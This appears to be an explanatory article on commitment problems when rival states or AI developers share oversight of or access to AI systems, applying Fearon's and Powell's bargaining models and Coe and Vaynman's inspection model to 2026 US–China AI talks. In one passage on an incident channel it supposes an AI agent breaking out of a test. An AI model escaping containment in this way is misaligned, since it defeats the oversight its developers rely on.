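# Commitment problems when AI developers or states share oversight or access with rivals

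## What rivals are asked to share, and what a commitment problem is

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because both know that at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. The idea comes from the study of bargaining and war. It bears on artificial intelligence because many proposals for managing the dangers of AI ask competitors to share oversight or access. Shared oversight lets a rival, or a body the rival trusts, inspect, monitor or veto what a party does with its AI systems. Shared access lets a rival use a party's models, computing power or technical knowledge.

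In a hypothetical example, one state, the leader, is about a year ahead of another, the laggard, in AI development, though the laggard could perhaps catch up. The leader does its most advanced work in ten large data centres, buildings full of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It offers to let the laggard's inspectors enter any of the ten at two days' notice to check that nobody is training a model above an agreed size. In return, the laggard would keep its own training below that size and give up a crash programme to catch up. The example assumes that both governments would prefer this deal to an unrestricted race.

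At the time of the offer, each side has a fairly obvious fear. The leader worries that the inspectors will work as spies, noting how engineers have wired the chips together and where the power lines enter the building, which would interest a saboteur. The laggard worries that the leader has an eleventh data centre it hasn't disclosed.

In three years, the leader may have found training methods that produce a far stronger model of the same permitted size. It would then have little need of the laggard's restraint and could shut out the laggard's inspectors, while the laggard, having disbanded its crash programme, could not rebuild it in time to matter. Or the inspectors may have learned enough for the laggard to close the gap, which would give it less reason to hold back. Neither government can tell today which of these futures it will get, but each can see that in one of them the other side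 will no longer have a reason to keep its promise. So the laggard may refuse the deal, or the leader may never offer it, although both would sign at once if somebody could guarantee that the deal would still be kept in the third year.

### Four things a rival can share

Inspection rights mostly put the host at risk. The host can end access at any time, but it can't erase what inspectors have already seen. Even the test used in an inspection can be sensitive. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which security agencies test the cyber abilities of American companies' new models against a classified benchmark. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the benchmark is secret because publishing the thresholds could reveal something about offensive and defensive cyber operations. A government that keeps the test secret at home will be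 reluctant to share it with a rival's inspectors. The inspecting side also takes a risk if it has slowed its own work in return for visits that the host can end.

A veto, or joint control, goes further. For example, a rule might require both governments to approve any training run above the agreed size. This makes the state that wants to train vulnerable, because its rival can stall the project or ask for a tariff concession with every approval. If the veto is only a clause in a treaty, the owner of the chips can quickly start ignoring it. If engineers have built the veto into the chips, so that they stop without the rival's signal, removing it could take a good deal of work, and the rival might notice.

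When a rival gets the use of models or computing power, both sides become vulnerable. The provider must fear that the user will turn the model against the provider's own networks or train a cheaper model on its answers, which is called distillation. The user must fear surveillance and a sudden cut-off. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities told users to uninstall the models of the American company Anthropic, citing security flaws that allow US surveillance of what users do. Chinese developers have also rented advanced chips in data centres outside China. An opinion column in the Hindustan Times, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, defends Washington's tolerance of this partly because it may have let the United States see the data going in and out. Asia Society recounts that in mid-2026 the US government used export rules to cut off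 foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. MacCarthy writes that such directives amount to an "effective kill switch".

This kind of access is the easiest grant to revoke, as long as the model stays on the provider's computers. Many Chinese companies instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. An order from Beijing could not erase the copies that foreign firms already have.

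Technical knowledge can't be taken back either, and sharing it exposes the giver to a risk that depends on the knowledge. A method for training models faster helps the recipient compete. A method for testing whether a model would help a terrorist build a biological weapon protects both governments against third parties and barely changes the balance between them. For roughly this reason, Asia Society suggests that weapons proliferation may be the most workable early subject for technical exchange between Washington and Beijing. Cyber operations are a much harder subject because each state is the other's target.

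Proposals tend to combine these grants. A veto is of little use to a government that cannot see what it is approving, so joint control usually includes some inspection. Inspectors who understand what they are inspecting usually pick up some technical knowledge.

### What sets a commitment problem apart

It is tempting to put a refusal like the laggard's down to ignorance or ill will, and sometimes that is correct.

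Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other cannot observe. If the laggard refuses a deal because it believes the leader is three years ahead, when the true gap is one, better information could make the deal possible. But a commitment problem can remain even when both sides have full information. If each government could read all of the other's files, the laggard would learn that the leader is one year ahead, sincere, and eager to sign. It would not learn what the leader will want in three years, because nobody in the leader's government has decided that yet.

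Distrust is a belief about the other side's character, and a long record of kept promises can reduce it. A commitment problem can arise even between governments whose leaders get along well. When Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, he told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But Trump has two years left in office. The two countries' first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the last change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because generalist diplomats ran the channel without the backing of an institution that had technical capacity and authority over advanced models. A government deciding how much to rely on a promise has to consider such lapses,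 since they can do as much harm as a deliberate betrayal.

The prisoner's dilemma is a closer relative. In its one-shot form two people choose once, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate, and each does better by cheating whatever the other does. The temptation is there from the start. In the data-centre case both governments may be quite content to keep the deal in the first year and the second, and the temptation arrives only when one of them has grown stronger. This affects the cure. People who face a prisoner's dilemma again and again can often keep cooperation going, since cheating today costs them the other's cooperation tomorrow. That threat loses force against a leader that has pulled so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. (The two problems do overlap. A promise that nobody could break would solve both.)

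The laggard therefore lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because, when the time comes, the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. A promise can be sincere when it is signed without being credible in this sense. Some deals between rivals need no special enforcement mechanisms to be credible. If the two sides expect to stay about equally strong and each keeps gaining from the arrangement, both will generally have reason to keep their promises. Large shifts in strength can remove that reason. Political scientists have analysed such shifts in a formal bargaining model, and many people expect them in AI.

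### Four ways a deal can fail

Failure covers several different events, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In the data-centre case they would look like this:

- **Refusal at the start.** The laggard turns the offer down, or the leader never makes it. Nobody has broken a promise, and the race goes on as before.
- **Secret cheating.** The leader signs, opens its ten data centres and trains a forbidden model in an eleventh. Verification, which means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, is chiefly a remedy for this, and researchers have proposed ways to do it while revealing little.
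- **Open withdrawal.** In the third year the leader announces that the visits are over. Better verification would not have helped, since the inspectors standing outside the gate already know. What might have helped is a heavy cost for leaving, or some means for the laggard to recover quickly.
- **Exploiting what was learned.** The inspectors follow every rule, the laggard stays under the size limit, and its engineers copy the layout of the leader's chips anyway. The agreement may contain no clause against it. Showing inspectors less would reduce this danger, but it would also make secret cheating harder to catch.

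To renege is to break an agreement after accepting it. Secret cheating is clearly reneging. Open withdrawal is less clear, because many treaties have an exit clause, and a state that uses it has not formally broken the treaty, even if its partner was still relying on it. Refusing an agreement is never reneging, but governments often refuse because they expect the other side to cheat or withdraw later. A
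 short historical list of broken agreements may therefore mean only that governments signed the ones they considered safe.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two states with the most advanced AI have begun to talk, but so far they have asked very little of each other. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two countries. During Xi's state visit to Washington days later, the governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House promised the next exchange by November, but its fact sheet did not define an incident,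 as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, lists the same two items.

An incident channel is about the mildest form of sharing, since each government decides for itself what to tell. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. A report that an AI agent has broken out of a test also shows the rival where the defences were weak, so even this limited sharing raises the fear of exploitation. In mid-November the mechanism was not yet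 operational, and officials were relying on direct contact with one another, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But the meeting produced mostly a principle. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. China's state news agency put it more loosely, saying that Xi had called for joint work to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree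 on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military decisions, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work.

Bessent thinks such an understanding is separate from the AI race, and that keeping a human in major military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". He is partly right, because a government has its own reasons not to let software start a war, so it may keep this promise partly out of self-interest. But the desire for speed could weaken that restraint. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also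 reports a remark by Trump that is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view. The day after the summit, when he announced unspecified "joint guardrails", Trump said, "But whoever wins SI wins." If that means the winner will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, then any promise that depends on the rival's ability to retaliate lasts only until somebody wins.

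Meanwhile, each state limits the other's access. China has not approved any American model for use at home, and American AI companies officially do not serve Chinese users, though many Chinese researchers have reached their models through proxies abroad. The US Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems. According to MacCarthy, who described these limits in July, American officials suspect that Chinese groups would use advanced American models to attack US infrastructure, and Chinese leaders have a similar fear about their own networks. Chips are also restricted. Washington tightened its curbs on Chinese access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen summit, NDTV reports.

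Observers disagree about why the talks have produced so little. Robert Trager, a specialist in AI governance at Oxford, emphasizes mutual distrust and sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development (Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his essay in *Foreign Affairs*). Asia Society acknowledges the distrust but thinks bureaucracy may be the more immediate obstacle, because in both countries the people who can test advanced models are not the ones with authority. That would explain why an alert channel is slow to open, but it explains the chip curbs much less well. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, comes closest to describing a commitment problem when he says that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in China's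 position will hesitate to accept terms that keep it behind, and the leader has reason to doubt that any restraint would last once its rival caught up.

Nothing in the public record, including the White House's description of the September agreement, the Chinese list of outcomes and the reports from Shenzhen, mentions a right for either state to enter the other's data centres, examine its models or send in a third party to do so. A private understanding on inspection is possible, but the official American position makes it unlikely. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology.

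## Why a shift in power can defeat a deal both sides prefer

Two governments can both prefer a deal to a race and still end up racing. Political scientists studying war faced the same puzzle, and their explanation gave "commitment problem" its exact meaning. Their models were about armies and territory, so applying them to AI is an inference. But the reasoning requires only something valuable to divide, a costly way for either side to seize part of it, and nobody who can enforce a promise.

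### A puzzle about waste

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys value. However a war ends, the two sides could have agreed on the same outcome beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show why two rational governments failed to reach such a settlement, not just that one of them expected to gain from fighting.

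In his illustration, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them, an expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Many splits give both people more than $30, and both would do better with any of these than with a fight.

The same holds in general. Let p be state A's chance of winning a war, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be each side's cost of fighting, as a share of the prize. State A prefers any peaceful share above p − c<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and state B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. As long as war costs anything, both sides prefer every settlement between those two numbers to a war. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy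 taking risks and that they can divide the prize finely enough for a split to fall within the range.

Some prizes, such as a throne or perhaps a decisive lead in AI, are hard to divide. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he doubted that this happens often, since governments can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argues that indivisibility doesn't cause war even in principle. If a war would give A the whole prize with probability p, both sides would be better off drawing lots at the same odds and avoiding the damage of fighting. But the government that loses the draw still has its army and may fight anyway. So even when the prize is indivisible, the obstacle to a deal is that the loser can't credibly promise to accept the result.

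That leaves two explanations. One is private information combined with a reason to lie about it, as when a state exaggerates its strength to get better terms. The other is the commitment problem. Powell thinks political scientists had relied too heavily on the first, and he uses Britain in 1939 to illustrate its limits. British ministers made concessions to Hitler while they were unsure what he wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they were much surer of his aims and less willing to settle. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have brought them closer to a deal.

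### When the shift is larger than the savings

Powell's model has two states that divide a pie of size 1 in every round, forever. State 1 is weak now but expects to gain strength in the next round at the expense of state 2, which is strong now. Both know all of this. In the data-centre example, a leader that expects a breakthrough would be state 1, even though it is already ahead, and the laggard would be state 2. If the laggard expects to catch up instead, the roles are reversed.

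The model needs four quantities:

- **δ**, the discount factor, is what a payoff in the next round is worth today. At 0.99, next round's dollar is worth 99 cents now.
- **B** is the present value of all the pies together, 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ).
- **M<sub>1</sub>(t)** is what state 1 can secure for itself from round t onward by using force.
- **M<sub>2</sub>(t)** is the same for state 2.

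Fighting destroys some of the pie, so M<sub>1</sub>(t) and M<sub>2</sub>(t) add up to less than B. The difference, B − [M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t)], is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states together save by not fighting.

To stop state 2 from attacking today, state 1 has to offer it at least M<sub>2</sub>(t). In the current round it can hand over the whole pie, worth 1. For later rounds it can only make promises, and there is a limit to the promises that state 2 will believe. From the next round on, state 1 will be able to secure M<sub>1</sub>(t+1) by force, and everybody knows that it won't then settle for less. It can credibly promise only what is left over, B − M<sub>1</sub>(t+1), which is worth δ times that today. The deal therefore fails when

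M<sub>2</sub>(t) > 1 + δ[B − M<sub>1</sub>(t+1)].

Since 1 + δB is just B again, this is the same as M<sub>2</sub>(t) + δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) > B. State 2's claim today and state 1's claim tomorrow add up to more than there is to divide. Subtracting M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t) from both sides gives the condition in Powell's form:

δM<sub>1</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>1</sub>(t) > B − [M<sub>1</sub>(t) + M<sub>2</sub>(t)].

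If state 1's power rises over one round by more than the bargaining surplus, state 2 does better by fighting while it is still strong.

Powell considers a game with endless rounds in which power shifts once, after the first round. State 1 would win a war with probability p in the first round and p + Δ in any later round. War destroys a fraction d of everything, and the winner takes what remains. Suppose p is 0.3, d is 0.2 and the discount factor δ is 0.99, so that all the pies together are worth 100. If state 2 fights in the first round, it has a 0.7 chance of winning the remaining 80, so its expected payoff is 56.

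If Δ is 0.3, state 1 would have a 60 per cent chance of winning from the second round on. It could then get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of each pie by force, so state 2 can expect to keep at most 0.52. Even if state 2 takes the entire first pie, conceding is worth 1 + 0.99 × 52, about 52.5, which is less than it expects from fighting, so it fights. If Δ is 0.2, state 2 would keep 0.6 of each later pie and conceding would be worth about 60.4, enough for it to make peace.

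| Size of the shift (Δ) | Discount factor (δ) | Fighting now | Conceding | State 2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 56 | 52.5 | Fight |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 56 | 60.4 | Concede |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.68 | Concede |

In the first case, state 2 gives up a deal that both states would prefer to war. A promise to split every pie 34 to 66 forever would be worth 34 to state 1 and 66 to state 2, while war is worth 24 and 56. But from the second round state 1 could get 48 by fighting, so it would demand more than 34, and state 2 knows this in the first round.

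The last row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. Caring about the future, which helps to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, does harm here. A state that discounts heavily will take the large first pie and put up with the bad years later, while a patient one won't. As δ approaches 1 the first pie stops mattering, and the condition shrinks to a simple rule:

Δ(1 − d) > d.

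In this model, if war would destroy a fifth of everything, any shift in the odds of more than 25 percentage points causes war. If war would destroy a twentieth, a shift of about 5 points is enough, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Less destructive ways of fighting are therefore more dangerous, because keeping the peace saves less.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose state 1's chance rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in ten equal steps. State 1 can now hand over ten whole pies before its strength peaks, and waiting is worth about 56.6 to state 2, slightly more than war. Over five rounds the same rise would still bring a war, even though no single step is larger than the surplus. Powell's condition guarantees failure when it holds, but a deal can also fail when it doesn't. The problem is that state 1 has no way to hand over its future wealth early.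 In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that anything that lets the rising state commit to handing over more would help, and he mentions borrowing and aid from third parties.

"Fighting" here can include more than war. Powell applies the same condition to coups, and to political parties that write a rigid policy into law because they expect to lose office. A laggard that rejects the data-centre deal and keeps its crash programme similarly accepts a loss now to lock in a position it could not recover later.

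### Three sources of the shift

Fearon described three kinds of commitment problem, and Powell showed that a large, fast shift in power is at work in all of them.

The numerical example above is of a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. On Fearon's account, the attacker fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 worried that the growth of the Russian army would let Russia push harder in the Balkans and threaten the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have been glad to promise restraint in exchange for not being attacked. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder whatever it had intended before. He thinks the fear of decline made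 German leaders more willing to risk a war but wasn't enough to cause one, since Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

A first-strike advantage creates the same problem immediately. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction can't keep the peace between them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later. Suppose two equal states each have a 65 per cent chance of winning if they attack first and a 35 per cent chance if they wait, and that war again destroys a fifth of the pie. Each could expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the pie by attacking, so a peaceful deal would have to give each at least 52 per cent, which adds up to more than the whole. Powell treats this as another shift in power, since a state that negotiates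 for one more day gives its rival the chance to attack by surprise. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large. The great powers had lived at peace with the same weapons for years before July 1914. He thinks that a first-strike advantage more often narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems harder to solve.

In the remaining form, the settlement itself makes one side stronger at the other's expense. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought the defence of Leningrad depended on them. The islands were worth little compared with the damage a war would do. But the Finns refused, largely because they feared Stalin would use his improved position to press for more, and the Winter War followed. The Golan Heights raise the same difficulty, because an army there can threaten the land below.

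### How one concession leads to the next

A state in Finland's position may not fight at the first demand, even if it can see the others coming. In Powell's account, Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) found that the two states never fight if each small concession shifts the odds of winning a war only a little. The stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough that giving way is no worse for the weaker state than fighting.

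Suppose a state holds 70 per cent of a territory, and its chance of winning a war equals the share it holds. The whole territory yields 1 per round, so with a discount factor of 0.9, owning all of it forever is worth 10. Fighting a war would reduce the state's payoff by 5, which makes fighting worth 7 − 5 = 2. Its rival demands 5 per cent of the territory. If the state concedes, it gets 0.65 this round from the remaining 65 per cent. Fighting next round would be worth 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, or 1.35 today. Conceding is therefore also worth 2, so the state may as well concede. But the rival can repeat the demand in the next round, and the state will again do no better by fighting. After four concessions in total, the state holds half the territory, fighting is worth nothing to it, and the rival can demand the rest. There has been no war, but the state has got only 2 from a holding that would have been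 worth 7 if its rival had been able to commit to making no demands.

War becomes possible again when a single concession makes the odds of winning jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. How large the jump must be depends on which side has more bargaining power. If the side making demands can always push the other to the least it will accept, then in Powell's version any jump can be enough when both sides are patient. If the side giving way can keep what peace keeps from being destroyed, it has more to lose by fighting, and it fights only if the jump is larger than d/(1 − d). When war destroys a fifth, that threshold is 25 points, as before.

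Access to a rival's AI looks much like a concession of this kind. Suppose the leader, in return for the laggard's restraint, lets the laggard's scientists use its best model for medical research. The scientists get their medical results, but they also get faster at programming and designing experiments, and some of that skill reaches the laggard's own AI laboratories. When the deal comes up for renewal, the laggard could complete a crash programme in two years instead of four. Its threat to walk out is now more serious, and it asks for the newer model. The leader may well agree, since it would rather share one more model than lose the deal, and a year later the laggard asks for chips.

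A leader that foresees this may refuse the first request, even though granting it would do little harm by itself. In Fearon's game a state can only give way or fight, but the owner of an AI model can usually decline and carry on as before. So the most likely harm from this commitment problem, at least at first, is that a useful exchange never takes place.

The form of access should make a difference too. Use of a model on the leader's own computers, with a limit on the number of questions, comes close to the thin slices that keep the peace in Fearon's game. Handing over the model's weights, or a training method that the laggard hasn't found, is more like giving up the mountain pass. Hosted access is also easier to withdraw, whereas Finland would have needed an army to get its islands back. (Inspection can shift power in much the same way.)

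The comparison with territory is less apt here because the amount of territory is fixed, whereas two countries that share an AI model may cure more diseases or prevent more accidents than they could apart. In Powell's terms, this makes B larger, and if the gains last only as long as the cooperation does, the surplus grows too. A deal that creates enough value can survive a shift in power that would prevent a deal over land. How much value shared access would create, compared with the advantage it would hand over, is an empirical question outside Powell's model.

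### Can rivals deter the shift itself?

Powell's condition takes the shift in power as given. He admits in the handbook chapter that the shift has to be very large, and that this requirement may seem suspect because governments partly choose how strong to be. A state that sees that it is losing power can spend less on consumption and more on arms.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, take this objection further, arguing that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than differences in economic growth. Such investments take time to produce weapons. If the rival can see one being made, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, and a government that expects this won't invest. So in their model, peace prevails when investment is perfectly visible. When investment might be hidden, a state may hope to present its rival with a finished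 weapon, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone.

In *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Matthew Adam Kocher explains Debs and Monteiro's argument with examples. Japan and West Germany grew faster than the United States in the 1980s, but they didn't build powerful militaries to match, and Washington never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not gaining economically on the United States, yet an Iranian bomb would have transformed the relationship between them. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they trace to uncertainty about whether Saddam Hussein had a weapons programme. A comment below Kocher's article quotes an objection from the political scientist David Lake, who saw little uncertainty in Washington because everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. If Lake is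 right, the invasion was based on a false belief that no one in the administration doubted, and it would be a rather poor fit for a theory that relies on uncertainty.

Kocher concludes that the classic commitment problem can't explain preventive war. That seems too strong, because the argument shows only that a rival able and willing to strike can deter investments that are visible and slow. If any of those conditions fails, Powell's problem returns. Large data centres are slow to build and hard to hide, so they fit the argument fairly well. A better training method known only to a few dozen researchers fits it badly, as does an ordinary commercial model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. Even where the argument holds, the parties rely on a standing threat of attack instead of a promise, and few governments would call that a successful deal.

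In Fearon's model, a rising state can also gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this removes its rival's motive to attack. European powers did something similar when they let a state's neighbours take territory to compensate for its gains.

Another challenge concerns uncertainty about a rival's aims. Fearon and Powell leave this uncertainty out and model two sides that disagree about who gets what. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. If the declining state contains its rival in limited ways, short of war, a hostile rival gains less by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes strong enough evidence of good intentions to keep the declining state from attacking, even when the shift in power is large. But when both sides know that their goals conflict, preventive war is again possible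 in the model.

A deal can also fail without any shift in power. Powell describes a separate mechanism in which the cost of staying armed drives a state to attack. If both sides are patient and neither gains much from striking first, at least one will prefer war whenever the arms needed for mutual deterrence use up a larger share of their joint resources than war would destroy. This would happen, for example, if arms used up a quarter of those resources and war would destroy a fifth. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could push the United States into war or a kind of dictatorship. An agreement to disarm together would remove that cost, but each side would have to trust the other not to rearm.

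### Why would fighting end the problem?

In Powell's main examples, war ends with the elimination of the loser, so the winner has no more promises to make to it. But Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 (64 per cent) ended before either side had won a total military victory. If the two sides could make peace while their commitment problem remained, that problem can hardly have caused the war, so a good theory has to explain what changed between the start of the fighting and the peace.

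In their own model, war is a series of battles. Before each battle, the two sides can agree on how to divide everything they have, including the prize, and then each decides whether to attack. A side caught by surprise bears the whole risk of collapse in that battle. Every battle also uses up resources on both sides.

Peace lasts in this game only if each side believes that a surprise attack would bring a long and ruinous war. But both would want to settle again as soon as they could, so neither can convincingly threaten to fight for long, and this weakens the deterrent against a surprise attack. War gradually consumes the wealth that such an attack might win. Eventually the possible gain is smaller than the punishment, and the two sides can stop fighting. By then both may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

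This fills a gap in Powell's account and changes its conclusion. A large shift in power is no longer enough to cause a war, since a sufficiently frightening and believable threat of retaliation can prevent one. The size of the shift depends partly on what the two sides choose to do. The model is built around surprise attacks. Its creators expect the lesson to apply to other kinds of shift, but it is not obvious that it applies to a contest over knowledge. Battles can use up soldiers and factories, but a discovery about how to train AI models survives even if the building where it was made is destroyed.

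### Laboratory evidence

Historical wars are poor tests of these claims because governments usually have private information and a commitment problem at the same time. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Kai Quek (2015) used laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of each on the risk of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased how often conflict occurred. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. Quek also examined Japanese decision-making on the eve of the Pacific War to see whether the laboratory result was realistic, and he reports that the historical evidence is consistent with the experiments.

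The contrast between the two causes matters more here than the rise in conflict, because it gives some reason to doubt that greater openness alone would save a failing deal once power is shifting. People in a laboratory lose only a few dollars when somebody reneges, so one shouldn't use their behaviour to estimate how often states go to war. But the bargaining models depend on the pattern of payoffs rather than their size, and an experimenter can reproduce that pattern.

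In later experiments by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), high costs of fighting almost eliminated such conflicts, provided that the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. Both parts of this finding fit Powell's condition. When fighting costs more, the two sides save more by avoiding it, and an immediate payment is the only part of the rising side's offer that the other side doesn't have to take on trust.

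## Why a rival's inspectors may be refused

If a rival can deter any arming it can see, as Debs and Monteiro argue, a state could reassure its rival by letting it inspect, but governments have seldom done so. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a "transparency–security trade-off". An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help the inspector win a conflict. A state that expects this will refuse inspections even if it is complying.

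Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare. A state can make its own arming visible by granting enough access, and the savings would be large, since the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. A full explanation must also cover why states don't grant that access.

### Two requirements for an inspection deal

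In the model, two states bargain over a prize in every period. One state, the host, may secretly invest in a new weapon, and the other, the inspector, can respond by attacking or by building up its own arms. The model treats these responses alike because both are costly ways of preserving the inspector's relative strength. In a deal, the host promises not to arm and the inspector offers it better terms. Sometimes the inspector can see enough with spies and satellites that the host doesn't have to let it in. When it can't, the host must give it access, and the deal must meet the two conditions that make up the model's Proposition 3.

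Write A for the inspector and B for the host. As in Powell's model, δ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − δ) is the value of the whole prize over all time. The other quantities are these:

- **λ** is the chance that one period of secret effort gives the host a working weapon. Once the weapon works, everybody knows about it.
- **τ<sub>o</sub>** is the chance that an inspector with access notices an effort that hasn't succeeded yet.
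- **k** is what a period of effort costs the host.
- **W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup>** is what the host can expect once it has the weapon.
- **V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>** is what the host can expect if the inspector catches and punishes it.
- **V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>** is what the host can expect if it shuts the inspector out and the deal collapses before the weapon works.
- **W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup>** is what the inspector can expect from an attack or an arms race while it still has access.
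- **S** is the surplus, which is what remains of the whole prize after each side has received what it would get under punishment.

The transparency requirement is

δ[λ + τ<sub>o</sub>(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> − V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup>].

The left side is the reward that the host risks by cheating, and the right side is the host's average gain from cheating, minus the cost. The inspector can offer at most S for good behaviour. The host loses this reward if the weapon works, because everybody then knows about it, or if the weapon doesn't work yet but the inspector notices the effort.

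The security requirement is

1 + δW<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup> − k + δ[λW<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> + (1 − λ)V<sub>c</sub><sup>B</sup>] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The second requirement deals with open betrayal. The inspector could use what it has seen to attack or out-arm the host. The host could take its share for the current period (the "1"), then end access and arm openly. A deal must give each side at least as much as it could get by betraying the other, so the two amounts together can't exceed the whole prize. More access raises τ<sub>o</sub>, which helps meet the first requirement, but it also tends to raise W<sub>o</sub><sup>A</sup>, which makes the second harder to meet.

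Suppose the inspector could learn only whether the host was arming. The second requirement would hold automatically, because the two sides together can't get more than the whole prize from a failed deal. The first would hold if the host granted enough access, which it would have no reason to withhold. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the inspector would learn of cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Neither side would have lost anything militarily by signing, and both would have saved the cost of arming.

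Debs and Monteiro blame hidden investment for preventive war. Coe and Vaynman argue that a commitment problem causes this hiding, since the host hides because the inspector can't promise not to exploit what it sees. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they add that when there is no deal, the host refuses inspection even though everybody knows it is arming. It does so to protect its position in a future conflict rather than to conceal a violation. They also extend the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect, which is closer to the AI case. No deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

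### What a faster technology does to the numbers

This example uses δ = 0.95, which makes the whole prize worth 20, with k = 0.2, W<sub>n</sub><sup>B</sup> = 12, V<sub>p</sub><sup>B</sup> = 6 and S = 2. If secret arming succeeds with probability 0.1 per period, cheating is worth −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.37 to the host. The reward at risk is 1.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ<sub>o</sub>), so the inspector needs about an 11 per cent chance of detecting cheating. Raising only the chance of success to 0.3 makes cheating worth 1.51 and increases the required detection probability to about 71 per cent.

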